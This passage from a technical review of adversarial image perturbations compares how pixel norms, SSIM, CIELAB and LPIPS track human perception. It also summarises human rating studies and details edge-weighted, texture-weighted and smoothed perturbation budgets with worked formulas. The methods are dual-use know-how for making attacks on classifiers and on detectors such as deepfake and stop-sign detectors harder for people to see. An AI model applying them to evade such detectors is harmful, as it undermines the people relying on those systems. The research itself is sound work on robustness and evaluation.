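|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, on average 4–5% of pixels | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity-norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People usually notice a change to a picture long before they would misname it, so misnaming is strong evidence that a change is visible, while correct naming is only weak evidence that it is hidden. Sharif and colleagues also stress that the results show what the limits permit, and a particular attack may still produce changes that nobody sees.

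Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, makes a similar point with handwritten digits. Under the 0-, 1- and 2-norms, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. In one example, a 7 and a 9 are only 19.9 apart in the 1-norm. Their infinity-norm distance is 0.996, almost the maximum, which favors using the infinity-norm. But that advantage depends partly on the strong contrast between pen strokes and background. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, Sharif and colleagues misled most viewers with perturbations that had an infinity-norm of 0.1.

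In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) asked 20 students and researchers to pick the altered pictures most similar to an original. The participants' choices were consistent with one another but differed from the 1-norm's ranking by more than one picture on average.

### How tight a limit would have to be

Defenders of norms can reply that the limits in these tests were too loose. An infinity-norm limit of 0.1 lets each value change by up to 25 brightness levels, more than three times the common limit of 8/255. A 2-norm of 6, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits might be enough to ensure similarity, but add that attacks might then find no successful perturbation.

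A small enough limit on the infinity-norm guarantees that a perturbation is invisible in the saved picture, because a change of less than half a brightness level disappears when the picture is saved as an ordinary file. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the early use of the infinity-norm to this idea and calls the choice "reasonable but arbitrary".

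The medians from Sen and colleagues suggest how restrictive a tight limit would be. To keep the 96 scattered pixels on the panda below the median threshold, a 1-norm limit would have to be under 8,928. The gradient-sign pattern became noticeable at a 1-norm about 120 times as large. Under the limit, that pattern could change at most 8,927 of the picture's 268,203 values, each by one level.

The infinity-norm does better on these patterns. The gradient-sign pattern on the panda became noticeable when each value had changed by about 4 levels, and the projected gradient descent pattern on the macaw became noticeable at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels. A limit of one level would be below every median given here, but it would also exclude scattered changes of 30 or 50 levels that the typical participant did not notice.

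A tight limit can keep changes out of sight, but it also excludes many changes that people would miss. A defender who tests a model only within the limit learns nothing about those. The usual limit of 8/255 isn't tight enough to hide the gradient-sign pattern on the panda from most participants. Half of them noticed it at 4/255 or less, though they were looking for a change and could check the original.

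### SSIM, CIELAB and LPIPS

SSIM compares two pictures window by window. For each window, it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) × (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here x is a window of the original and y is the same window of the altered picture. Their pixel values have averages μₓ and μᵧ, standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, and covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both windows. The three constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

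Unlike a p-norm, SSIM accounts for some masking. If an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, unrelated to the picture, without changing the average brightness, then with C₂ = 0.0009 and C₃ half of that, a smooth wall with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.55 and a hedge with a standard deviation of 0.20 scores 0.99. The CIFAR-10 results from Sharif and colleagues suggest that SSIM captures something norms miss. At the same 2-norm of 6, people named 89% of pictures correctly when the attack began from a high-SSIM picture and 57% when it began from a low-SSIM one.

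SSIM underrates similarity when the content moves, because it compares each window only with the window in the same position. A slightly transformed picture of a horse in the 2018 paper has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. SSIM can also overrate similarity. Two portraits score 0.95 even though one has another person's face, while the original portrait and a noisy copy of it score only 0.87.

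CIELAB is a colour scale on which equal distances are meant to look roughly equal. A program first converts a pixel's red, green and blue values into three measures of light, X, Y and Z, and divides each by its value for white. For all but very dark colours, it then takes cube roots:

- L* = 116 · ∛Y − 16, for lightness
- a* = 500 · (∛X − ∛Y), from green to red
- b* = 200 · (∛Y − ∛Z), from blue to yellow

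The distance between two colours in CIELAB is ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²). Raising a grey pixel from 0.20 to 0.25 has the same p-norm as raising one from 0.80 to 0.85, but the first change gives a ΔE of 5.7 and the second gives 4.6.

Like a p-norm, CIELAB distance ignores a pixel's surroundings. A grey pixel on a smooth wall and an equally grey pixel in gravel get the same ΔE for the same change, although the change is harder to see in the gravel.

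LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares pictures through the features that a neural network computes from them:

1. Run both pictures through a trained image network and record the features at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of features to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's scaled features from the other's and square the differences.
4. Multiply each squared difference by a weight for that feature and add up the results.
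5. Average over positions and add up the layers.

If a position in the original picture has two features with values 3 and 4, they become 0.6 and 0.8 after scaling. If the altered picture has 4 and 3 there, they become 0.8 and 0.6, so both squared differences are 0.04. With weights of 1 and 0.5, that position adds 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 to the distance. The weights come from training on human judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original.

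LPIPS can stop matching human judgement when the changes are unlike the distortions it was trained on. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) compared 15 distances and quality scores, including LPIPS and SSIM, with people's ratings of pictures from six attacks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure and the ratings put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For four of the attacks, the highest correlation among the 15 measures was only 0.10 to 0.17, so the correlation for LPIPS was no higher. On a fifth attack, SSIM had the lowest correlation of the 15, at 0.07. Attackers can also optimise SSIM or LPIPS directly, which may produce pictures that score well but look wrong.

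### Ratings of attacks without a norm limit

The six attacks are "unrestricted", meaning that no norm limits how much they change the pixels. Papers on such attacks often claim that people can't see the changes. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 346 participants, after screening out people who failed checks of colour vision, comprehension or attention. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, drawn at random, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw one picture at a time, so the study measures whether a picture looks suspicious without the original for comparison.

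Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare the average ratings of real and altered photographs. If an ordinary test finds no difference between two averages, they may be the same, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a set margin. They chose a margin of 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between simulated groups of participants. An attack passes only if the data give strong evidence that the averages for real and altered photographs differ by no more than 0.2 points.

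All six attacks failed:

| Attack | How it changes the picture | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours areas with a colourisation model | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Gives each segment colours from a realistic range | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
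| DiffAttack | Alters a diffusion model's internal representation | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Samples pictures that keep the original's meaning | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's space of natural pictures | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The first three change colours. The others use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Failing an equivalence test does not alone prove that people see a difference, but these gaps are between 5 and 14 times the margin. AdvPP came closest to passing, and its participants were also less sure that the real photographs were real. A seventh attack, designed to work on models it has no access to, also failed the equivalence test, with a gap of 1.01, and fooled the classifier on fewer than 4% of the photographs.

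Automated scores were a poor substitute for human ratings. People gave Natural Color Fool the lowest average rating, but it had the best overall result on eight automated measures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated real photographs highly and gave negative ratings to most pictures from five of the attacks, but to only 29% of the AdvPP pictures. Rating a full set of 2,966 pictures with GPT-4o cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a study with human participants.

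The conditions were demanding for the attacks. The classifier had been adversarially trained against infinity-norm changes of up to 4/255, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary model would. The participants also knew that some pictures were altered and had read about common kinds of alteration, so they were more alert than someone seeing a picture by chance.

The main experiments included no attack with a p-norm limit on its pixel changes, so they can't show whether unrestricted changes are easier or harder to spot than norm-limited ones. The descriptions of the six attacks also don't mention a penalty or budget based on an edge map. DiffAttack often altered background edges and AdvPP sharpened some, but Fazlija and colleagues observed these effects in the finished pictures and do not describe them as limits on the search. cAdv and Natural Color Fool do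 use segments of the scene, and their low ratings are evidence that recolouring by region can be conspicuous when the colour change is large. The study did not test small changes that follow edges or regions.

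## Allowing larger changes at edges and in textured areas

A p-norm limit allows the same changes in a clear sky as in a hedge, although people notice them more easily in the sky. An edge-weighted budget gives each pixel its own limit, small where the picture is smooth and larger at edges and in texture. The attack then has to get most of its effect from a small part of the picture, so it needs larger changes there than under a uniform budget. Whether this makes the perturbation harder to see depends on how strongly those pixels affect the classifier's output and how well edges hide changes.

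### A separate limit for every pixel

Bassett and colleagues build such a budget in four steps:

1. Run a Sobel filter over the picture to get a weight w for each pixel, from 0 in a flat area to 1 at a strong edge.
2. Convert the picture to the CIELAB colour scale.
3. Limit the colour change at each pixel to α · w, where α is a single number for the whole picture.
4. Move each pixel as far as its limit allows in the direction that lowers the attack loss fastest, then convert the picture back to red, green and blue.

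Step 4 needs no search. If gᵢ is the loss gradient at pixel i, a list of three numbers for L*, a* and b*, the change is:

rᵢ = −α · wᵢ · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₂

Dividing the gradient by its 2-norm leaves only its direction. (The paper prints a plus sign, although it states the problem as lowering the loss.) Suppose α is 4 and the gradient at a pixel is (3, 4, 0). With a weight of 0.5, the pixel changes by (−1.2, −1.6, 0), a CIELAB distance of 2. With a weight of 0.05, as in a smooth area, it changes by (−0.12, −0.16, 0), a distance of 0.2.

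The method adds little computing time. Ten rounds took an average of 1.83 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.71 seconds for the fast gradient sign method, and the edge filter accounted for 0.02 seconds of the difference. Each round starts from the previous round's output, so a pixel can change by more than α · w over several rounds.

Bassett and colleagues tested the edge-weighted attack on 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier Inception v3 had labelled correctly. It succeeded on 91% of them in each of two tests, the first where any wrong label counted as success and the second where the target was "coffee mug". The fast gradient sign method and a CIELAB version without edge weights succeeded on 100% in both tests. L-BFGS, the penalty attack that Szegedy and colleagues introduced, also has no edge weights and succeeded on 92% in the first test and 100% in the second.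 Only 3% of the photographs resisted the edge-weighted attack in both tests, so most failures were not due to the photograph alone.

These rates do not compare the methods at equal budgets. For each method, Bassett and colleagues took the setting that fooled the classifier on the most of the first ten photographs. The norms of two example perturbations give a better idea of how the weights redistribute the change. In one, the classifier mistakes a submarine for a breakwater, and in the other, a tank for a mobile home:

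| Attack | Submarine: 1-norm | Submarine: 2-norm | Tank: 1-norm | Tank: 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 538 | 1.89 | 610 | 1.79 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1,558 | 3.82 | 1,621 | 3.98 |
| CIELAB limit only | (misprinted) | 3.83 | 1,617 | 3.90 |
| CIELAB limit with edge weights | 987 | 3.77 | 1,186 | 4.45 |

On the submarine image, the edge-weighted perturbation has a 1-norm 37% below that of the fast gradient sign method and almost the same 2-norm. The effective number of altered values is about 69,000, compared with 166,000 for the fast gradient sign method. On the tank image, the 1-norm is 27% lower and the 2-norm is 12% higher. In both images, the edge-weighted attack makes fewer but larger changes. L-BFGS has the lowest 2-norm on both images, but it also has the weakest result on the submarine, with only 44% confidence in the wrong label.

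According to Bassett and colleagues, every attack on the submarine image except the edge-weighted one left visible traces in the sky near the water and around the vessel's broadcasting equipment. They did not ask viewers to confirm this, but instead used Neural Image Assessment, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. Its score changed least for the edge-weighted pictures. This is weak evidence about visibility, because a person may notice a change that hardly affects a picture's quality.

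Edge-weighted perturbations still worked against a second target, a detector of face-swapped pictures. On 5,405 faces, they cut its average precision from 0.98 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect.

### What the weighting costs

The straight-line approximation gives a first estimate of how much strength an attack loses. Under a uniform infinity-norm limit of ε, the predicted drop in attack loss is ε · Σ|gᵢ|. With weights, each value changes by ε · wᵢ, so the predicted drop is ε · Σwᵢ|gᵢ|. The weighted attack therefore keeps this fraction of the gain:

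fraction kept = Σwᵢ|gᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

The formula also fits the CIELAB version if |gᵢ| is the 2-norm of the gradient at pixel i and is compared with the same limit α at every pixel.

Suppose 10% of the pixels lie on edges, with a weight of 1 and a gradient size of 3. The other 90% have a weight of 0.1 and a gradient size of 1. For every 100 pixels, the uniform attack gains 10 × 3 + 90 × 1 = 120, and the weighted attack gains 10 × 3 + 90 × 0.1 = 39. The weighted attack therefore keeps 39/120, or 0.325, of the uniform attack's gain.

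To recover the lost gain, the attacker has to divide the budget by 0.325. A limit of 8/255 everywhere becomes about 24.6/255 at edges and 2.5/255 elsewhere. The 2-norm barely changes, with the root-mean-square change rising from 8 to 8.1 brightness levels. The average change falls from 8 levels to 4.7, which lowers the 1-norm by 42%. Bassett and colleagues' submarine shows much the same pattern.

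The result depends heavily on the assumed gradient. In this table, each weighted attack has the same predicted effect as a uniform change of eight levels:

| Share of edge pixels | Gradient size at edges and elsewhere | Weight elsewhere | Fraction kept | Levels at edges | Levels elsewhere | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 24.6 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.190 | 42.1 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
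| 10% | 3 and 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 32.0 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 2% | 3 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 52.7 | 5.3 | 9.1 |

When the gradient has the same size everywhere, the fraction kept is the average weight. The attack then has to change edge pixels by 42 levels, and smooth areas still change by more than half as much as under the uniform limit. The weights weaken the attack less when the classifier is most sensitive to the pixels that the edge map marks. If the weights were proportional to the gradient sizes (1 at edges and one third elsewhere in the first row), the perturbation would have the shape that works best under a 2-norm limit. It would need to change edge pixels by 16 levels and other pixels by 5.3, with a root-mean-square change of only 7.2.

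*Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025) places the perturbation in areas that are both textured and important to the model. It finds these areas by combining a map of texture with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to map the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's decision.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Tripling the change at edges could make the error there about nine times as large, but an attack with many small steps can adapt to its limits, as the capped 1-norm attacks did.

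### Weights from local variation

An edge filter isn't the only way to find busy areas. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, use the standard deviation of the nine pixel values in a 3-by-3 window. The weighted distance between two pictures is then:

D = Σ |rᵢ| / SDᵢ

The distance D is a 1-norm that divides each change by the standard deviation of the area around it, so changes count more where the picture is smoother. A change of 0.05 adds 5 to D in a sky with a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.25 in foliage with a standard deviation of 0.20. In a perfectly flat area the standard deviation is zero, so any change makes D infinite and a limit on D rules it out.

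The attack ranks pixels by gradient multiplied by standard deviation, changes the top 20 by 0.01 each, and repeats until it reaches the limit on D. If the sky pixel has a gradient of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its score is 0.05. If the foliage pixel has a gradient of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.20, its score is 0.20. The attack therefore changes the foliage pixel, even though the classifier is five times as sensitive to the sky pixel.

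Luo and colleagues report average distances of 44.8 on handwritten digits and 52.0 on CIFAR-10 for their attack, compared with 80.3 and 92.3 for an attack that changes a few pixels by the maximum amount. Their attack uses this distance to choose pixels, so its low values are unsurprising. The only evidence that the distance matches what people see is a set of example pictures that Luo and colleagues judged themselves.

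After JPEG compression, their CIFAR-10 perturbations also kept the target label in 76% of cases, compared with 52% for the fast gradient sign method at the same distance of 70. Part of this advantage probably comes from the attack also widening the gap between the probabilities of the target label and the next label. The distance measure may contribute too, because at the same D it allows larger changes in busy areas, which can be harder for compression to remove.

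Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, treat some edges as places to avoid. They wanted to alter few pixels without leaving the conspicuous dots that a 0-norm attack produces. For each pixel they compute one standard deviation with its left and right neighbours, σₓ, and another with the neighbours above and below, σᵧ. The weight is the square root of the smaller one:

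σ = √min(σₓ, σᵧ)

A pixel on a clean vertical edge has the same value as the pixels above and below it, so σᵧ is zero and the pixel can't change at all. Croce and Hein's reason for this limit is that changes along edges parallel to the picture's sides are easy to spot.

In a greyscale picture, a pixel may change by up to κ · σ, where κ is a constant. In a colour picture, the limit for each channel is κ · σ times the channel's own value, so the change mostly makes the pixel lighter or darker without altering its hue. Because σ is the square root of the smaller standard deviation, the limit varies less between areas than the standard deviation does. With κ at 0.4, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, a mid-grey pixel can change by about 5 brightness levels where the smaller standard deviation is 0.01, and by about 25 where it is 0.25.

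The three kinds of weight can differ for the same pixel. The invented patches below each have a dark pixel (0.2) at the centre. All but the flat one contain three bright pixels (0.8), so those patches have the same overall variation. The Sobel filter subtracts the left column from the right and the top row from the bottom, counting the middle pixel of each twice, then takes the square root of the sum of the two squared differences. The table shows this result divided by 4.

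| Patch | Rows, top to bottom | Sobel strength | Standard deviation in 3-by-3 window | Croce and Hein's σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat area | 0.2 0.2 0.2 / 0.2 0.2 0.2 / 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | 0.2 0.2 0.8 / 0.2 0.2 0.8 / 0.2 0.2 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge | 0.2 0.8 0.8 / 0.2 0.2 0.8 / 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Irregular texture | 0.2 0.8 0.2 / 0.8 0.2 0.2 / 0.2 0.2 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

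The Sobel filter gives the clean edges about three times the weight of the texture, because the differences between the two sides of an edge have the same sign and add up, while those in irregular texture partly cancel out. Luo and colleagues' standard deviation treats the three patches alike. Croce and Hein's rule allows no change at the vertical edge but as much change at the diagonal edge as in the texture, so it protects only horizontal and vertical edges.

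Their limit weakens the attack considerably. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack that could give any 10 pixels any colour reduced accuracy to 2.2%. With the σ limit, the stronger of two attacks reduced it only to 27.6%, even though it could alter 100 pixels. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 3.6% when the attack could change 15 pixels without the limit, and 49.2% when it could change 50 pixels with the limit. The attack's loss of strength is much larger than the nine percentage points in Bassett and colleagues' test, but here the attack also had to leave at least nine tenths of the pixels unchanged.

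Training the CIFAR-10 classifier on σ-limited attacks raised its accuracy under the same attack from 27.6% to 62.8% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.4% to 76.2%. Croce and Hein call σ-limited perturbations imperceivable, but they base this on enlarged examples rather than a test with viewers.

### A penalty on distance from the nearest edge

In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) replace the per-pixel limit with a penalty that depends on how far a pixel is from an edge. A neural network first estimates the probability M that each pixel lies on an edge. If D is the distance to the nearest detected edge, the penalty weight W comes from two formulas (with the paper's symbols simplified):

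a = m + (1 − m) · exp(−D² / 2b²)

W = s + (1 − s) · [1 − (1 − k + kM) · a]

Here a is 1 on an edge and falls towards m with distance, at a rate that b controls. The constant k controls how much the edge probability affects the weight, and s keeps the weight above zero. With invented settings of m = 0.1, b = 2, k = 0.5 and s = 0.01, a pixel on an edge with probability 1 has a weight of 0.01. The weight rises to 0.68 two pixels from the edge and 0.95 ten pixels from it.

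The optimiser multiplies each pixel's weight by a soft count of whether the pixel has changed. The count is 0.46 for a change of 0.1 and 0.99 for a change of 0.5, so a change five times as large only about doubles the penalty. Changing one pixel in the middle of a smooth area adds about the same penalty as changing 95 pixels on an edge, each by the same amount. A separate term, the squared 2-norm, discourages very large changes.

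Kuriabov and colleagues want people to notice the changes, because they aim to explain a classifier's mistakes by showing a person the smallest understandable change that would correct them. They favour edges because edges attract attention and because altering them is more likely to change an object's shape. If they are right about shape, classifiers may also be more sensitive to changes at edges, so an attacker who favours edges could succeed with smaller changes.

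Kuriabov and colleagues tested the penalty on 50 misclassified photographs of flowers. Their method altered fewer pixels than two other explanation methods, and the altered pixels were closer to edges on average, which is what the penalty rewards. After the search, the program also undoes the smallest changes, up to a threshold of at most ten brightness levels, as long as the label stays correct. They justify this by saying changes of fewer than ten levels are typically imperceptible. That is doubtful for changes that cover a whole picture, because the typical participant in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed the gradient-sign pattern on the panda at about four levels.

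### Whether a clean edge hides as much as texture

Kuriabov and colleagues' reason for choosing edges is also an objection to hiding a perturbation there. For example, the outline of a roof against the sky is a strong edge between two smooth areas. Viewers can predict what it should look like, so an irregular row of lighter and darker pixels along it may stand out. They can't predict the details of gravel or leaves in the same way, so a similar change there is less likely to be noticed.

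Research on just-noticeable differences largely supports the objection. *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference (JND) estimation with image decomposition* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2010) assumes that people notice distortions more easily at edges than in textured regions. A companion letter, *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2010), says that earlier models estimated texture masking inaccurately because they did not separate it from edge masking. It therefore uses total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, to separate edges from texture so that each can have its own threshold.

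Some of these models use an edge map to reduce the permitted change. *Survey on JND* (Wu, 2019) begins its history of the field with a model by Chou and Li that combines background brightness with contrast masking. Yang and colleagues then added a Canny edge detector to protect edge regions. Bassett and colleagues instead use an edge map to mark where the largest changes are allowed.

The survey also shows two noisy copies of the same scene. One has noise spread evenly, and the other has noise distributed according to a map of just-noticeable differences. Both have the same mean squared error, equivalent to about 12 brightness levels per pixel, but their quality is obviously different. This supports weighting changes by visibility, though it does not show how much of the benefit comes from edges and how much from texture.

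Some textures hide changes better than others. Wu, Qi and Shi (2013) argue that regular areas mask changes weakly because their structure repeats, while irregular areas mask them strongly. On this view, a brick wall would hide less than gravel with the same contrast. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*, likewise say that contrast masking alone cannot explain how the contents of a picture interact.

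Research on just noticeable differences suggests that limits on changes should be smallest in smooth areas, larger at clean edges, and largest in irregular texture. *Structural uncertainty based just noticeable difference estimation* (Wu, Lin and Shi, 2014) reports that existing models already worked well for smooth and edge regions, and that their main error was to underestimate how much change disorderly texture can hide. *Just Noticeable Difference Estimation For Images with Free-Energy Principle* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2013) makes the same criticism.

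An experiment on peripheral vision also supports this, though less directly. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, participants tried to tell a photograph from a copy in which a small patch had been replaced with synthetic texture. How visible the patch was depended on whether it lay in a texture-like or a scene-like part of the picture. In the paper's earlier experiment, viewers detected finer distortions in scene-like pictures than in texture-like ones. However, the patches replaced part of the photograph, whereas an adversarial perturbation usually adds a faint pattern to it, and "scene-like" covers more than clean edges.

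The masking rule from Zhang and colleagues' laboratory considers similarity as well as contrast, which suggests one reason for the difference. A clean edge has high contrast, but its detail runs in one direction, while pixel-by-pixel noise has detail in every direction. Irregular texture is more like the noise and should hide it better. By the same reasoning, a change that slightly strengthens or weakens the whole edge could be hard to see, so the visibility of a change at an edge depends on its shape as well as its size.

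Attention may also affect how visible changes are. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones. Eyes have strong edges, but people also look at them first. The changes around the eyes were also clustered, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Many attacks and related methods still do not distinguish edges from texture, and neither does the map in *Active Image Indexing*. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) criticises Luo and colleagues, as well as Croce and Hein, for not modelling edges and textures explicitly. *SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that score picture quality, computes a perturbation and then uses a map of just-noticeable differences to remove the parts people would be likely to notice, so the map's accuracy limits how well this filtering works.

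The attack in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) separates edges from texture and allows larger changes at edges. It first uses a directional filter to find pixels where brightness changes quickly. It labels such a pixel as texture if more than 40% of the surrounding pixels also respond strongly to the filter, and as an edge otherwise. It then multiplies each change by 1 in smooth areas, 0.5 in texture and 0.3 at edges, and adds up the squares. A change of two levels in texture or about 3.3 levels at an edge therefore adds as much to the total as a change of one level in a smooth area.

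This reverses the order in the models of just-noticeable differences, and Quan and colleagues give no specific reason for it. Their results can't show which order is right. On 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with 12,000 queries to the classifier, the weighted attack reached a median SSIM of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for an attack that minimised the 2-norm. Both attacks made changes of almost the same overall size, about 8.5 levels per value. With a different search method, weighting raised SSIM from 0.55 to 0.80 but also increased the change from about 11 levels to 14. Either order could raise SSIM, because SSIM doesn't distinguish variance caused by edges from variance caused by texture. Quan and colleagues also report that people found their pictures less visibly altered than those from the baseline methods. That result supports using weights over a plain norm, but it provides little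 evidence about the relative weights of edges and texture.

A designer who accepts the objection can lower the weight on clean edges. In the worked example, suppose that the busiest 10% of pixels consist of 4% clean edges and 6% texture. Reducing the weight on clean edges from 1 to 0.3 lowers the fraction of the gain kept from 0.325 to 0.255. To match a uniform change of eight levels, the attack must now change texture by about 31 levels instead of 25, clean edges by 9 instead of 25, and smooth areas by 3, which is slightly more than before. This can make the perturbation less visible only if the texture can hide the extra change.

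## Perturbations that follow boundaries and regions

An edge-weighted budget limits how far each pixel can change, but it lets two neighbouring pixels on a smooth wall change in opposite directions, which makes the wall look speckled. Another group of methods instead limits the difference between the changes to neighbouring pixels, so the wall can become lighter or darker, but only evenly. Most of these methods use the picture to decide where the perturbation may change abruptly.

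### Total variation

Total variation is the simplest of these limits, and it ignores the picture. It adds up the differences between each value of the perturbation and the values below it and to its right:

TV(r) = Σ |r(i+1, j) − r(i, j)| + |r(i, j+1) − r(i, j)|

Here i is the row and j is the column. A uniform change to the whole picture has a total variation of zero, however large it is. In the earlier row of four roof pixels and four lawn pixels, the "change by region" pattern (+0.03 on the roof, −0.03 on the lawn) has a total variation of 0.06, and the "change at the edge" pattern has 0.24. But moving the first pattern's jump from the edge of the roof to the middle of the roof leaves its total at 0.06, because the formula doesn't use the scene's pixels.

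A gradual change from +0.03 to −0.03 also totals 0.06, so the formula penalises it as much as a single jump. Squaring the differences would penalise the gradual change less, because one jump of 0.06 would add 0.0036 and six steps of 0.01 would add only 0.0006 in total.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) penalised total variation instead of a p-norm. They wanted patterns that would make YOLO v2, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, miss a stop sign. A p-norm penalty produced very pixelated patterns that worked less well, especially from a distance. Total variation gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away, probably because a distant camera merges several pixels of the pattern into one. Neighbouring changes of +0.1 and −0.1 then cancel out, while two changes of +0.1 remain.

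The detector missed a sign covered by a full-size altered print in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues describe the p-norm comparison only from initial experiments, so these rates don't measure how much total variation contributed. The patterns were also plainly visible, and smoothness was used to make them work at a distance rather than to hide them.

### Smoothing guided by the picture

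To tie smoothness to the scene, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, link each pixel to its near neighbours. The weight of a link is:

wᵢⱼ = (similarity of the colours at i and j) × (closeness of i and j)

Two neighbouring sky pixels have a strong link, and a sky pixel next to a roof pixel has a weak one. The method starts from an unrestricted list of raw changes, z, and looks for the smoothed list r that minimises:

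(α/2) · Σ wᵢⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α) · Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)²

The first sum penalises differences between linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to the raw changes. α ranges from 0 (no smoothing) to just under 1. The paper's full version also divides each change in the first sum by the square root of the pixel's total link weight, and rescales the result so that a uniform raw change is left unchanged.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, and the raw changes are +4, −2, +1 and +3 brightness levels. If the link across the edge has a weight of zero, the smoothing treats each pair separately. It keeps the pair's average and multiplies the difference within the pair by (1 − α)/(1 + α). The average is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the changes tend to 1, 1, 2, 2 as α approaches 1:

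| α | No link across the edge | Link across the edge at 5% of full strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, −2, 1, 3 | 4, −2, 1, 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.00, 0.00, 1.67, 2.33 | 2.03, 0.02, 1.60, 2.31 |
| 0.95 | 1.08, 0.92, 1.97, 2.03 | 1.29, 1.15, 1.70, 1.77 |
| 0.997 | 1.00, 1.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 1.45, 1.44, 1.50, 1.51 |

The right-hand column shows that strong smoothing leaks across an edge even when the link there is weak. A row this short exaggerates the leak. If each pixel has equal links to its four nearest neighbours, the smoothing reaches roughly √(α/(4(1 − α))) pixels, or about nine at α = 0.997, the setting Zhang and colleagues used for photographs. In a large region, the leak therefore mainly affects pixels near the edge. Because the reach is short, the perturbation can also still vary gradually across a wide sky.

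In textured areas, neighbouring pixels differ, so their links are weak and the raw changes mostly remain. The finished perturbation is smooth where the picture is smooth and rough where it is rough, and it can change abruptly at edges. It therefore relies on both visual masking in texture and even changes within regions.

### Where the smoothing goes in the attack

Zhang and colleagues built the smoothing into the attack by Carlini and Wagner. The search adjusts the raw changes z, but the classifier only ever receives the picture with the smoothed changes s(z) added:

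minimise J(x + s(z)) + λ · ‖s(z)‖₂²

At each step, the program smooths z, runs the classifier, and passes the gradient back through the smoothing to update z. Every candidate is therefore smooth in the required way. The method doesn't add a penalty on differences between linked pixels because, with one, the search would take many steps to carry information across the picture, as each link spans only a short distance.

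They also tried a shortcut they call "quick and dirty", which smooths the gradient before each step of projected gradient descent. The table gives the success rate and the average 2-norm of the successful perturbations:

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Photographs, InceptionV3 | Photographs, ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| The same with smoothing built in | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |
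| Projected gradient descent | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| The same with the shortcut | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |

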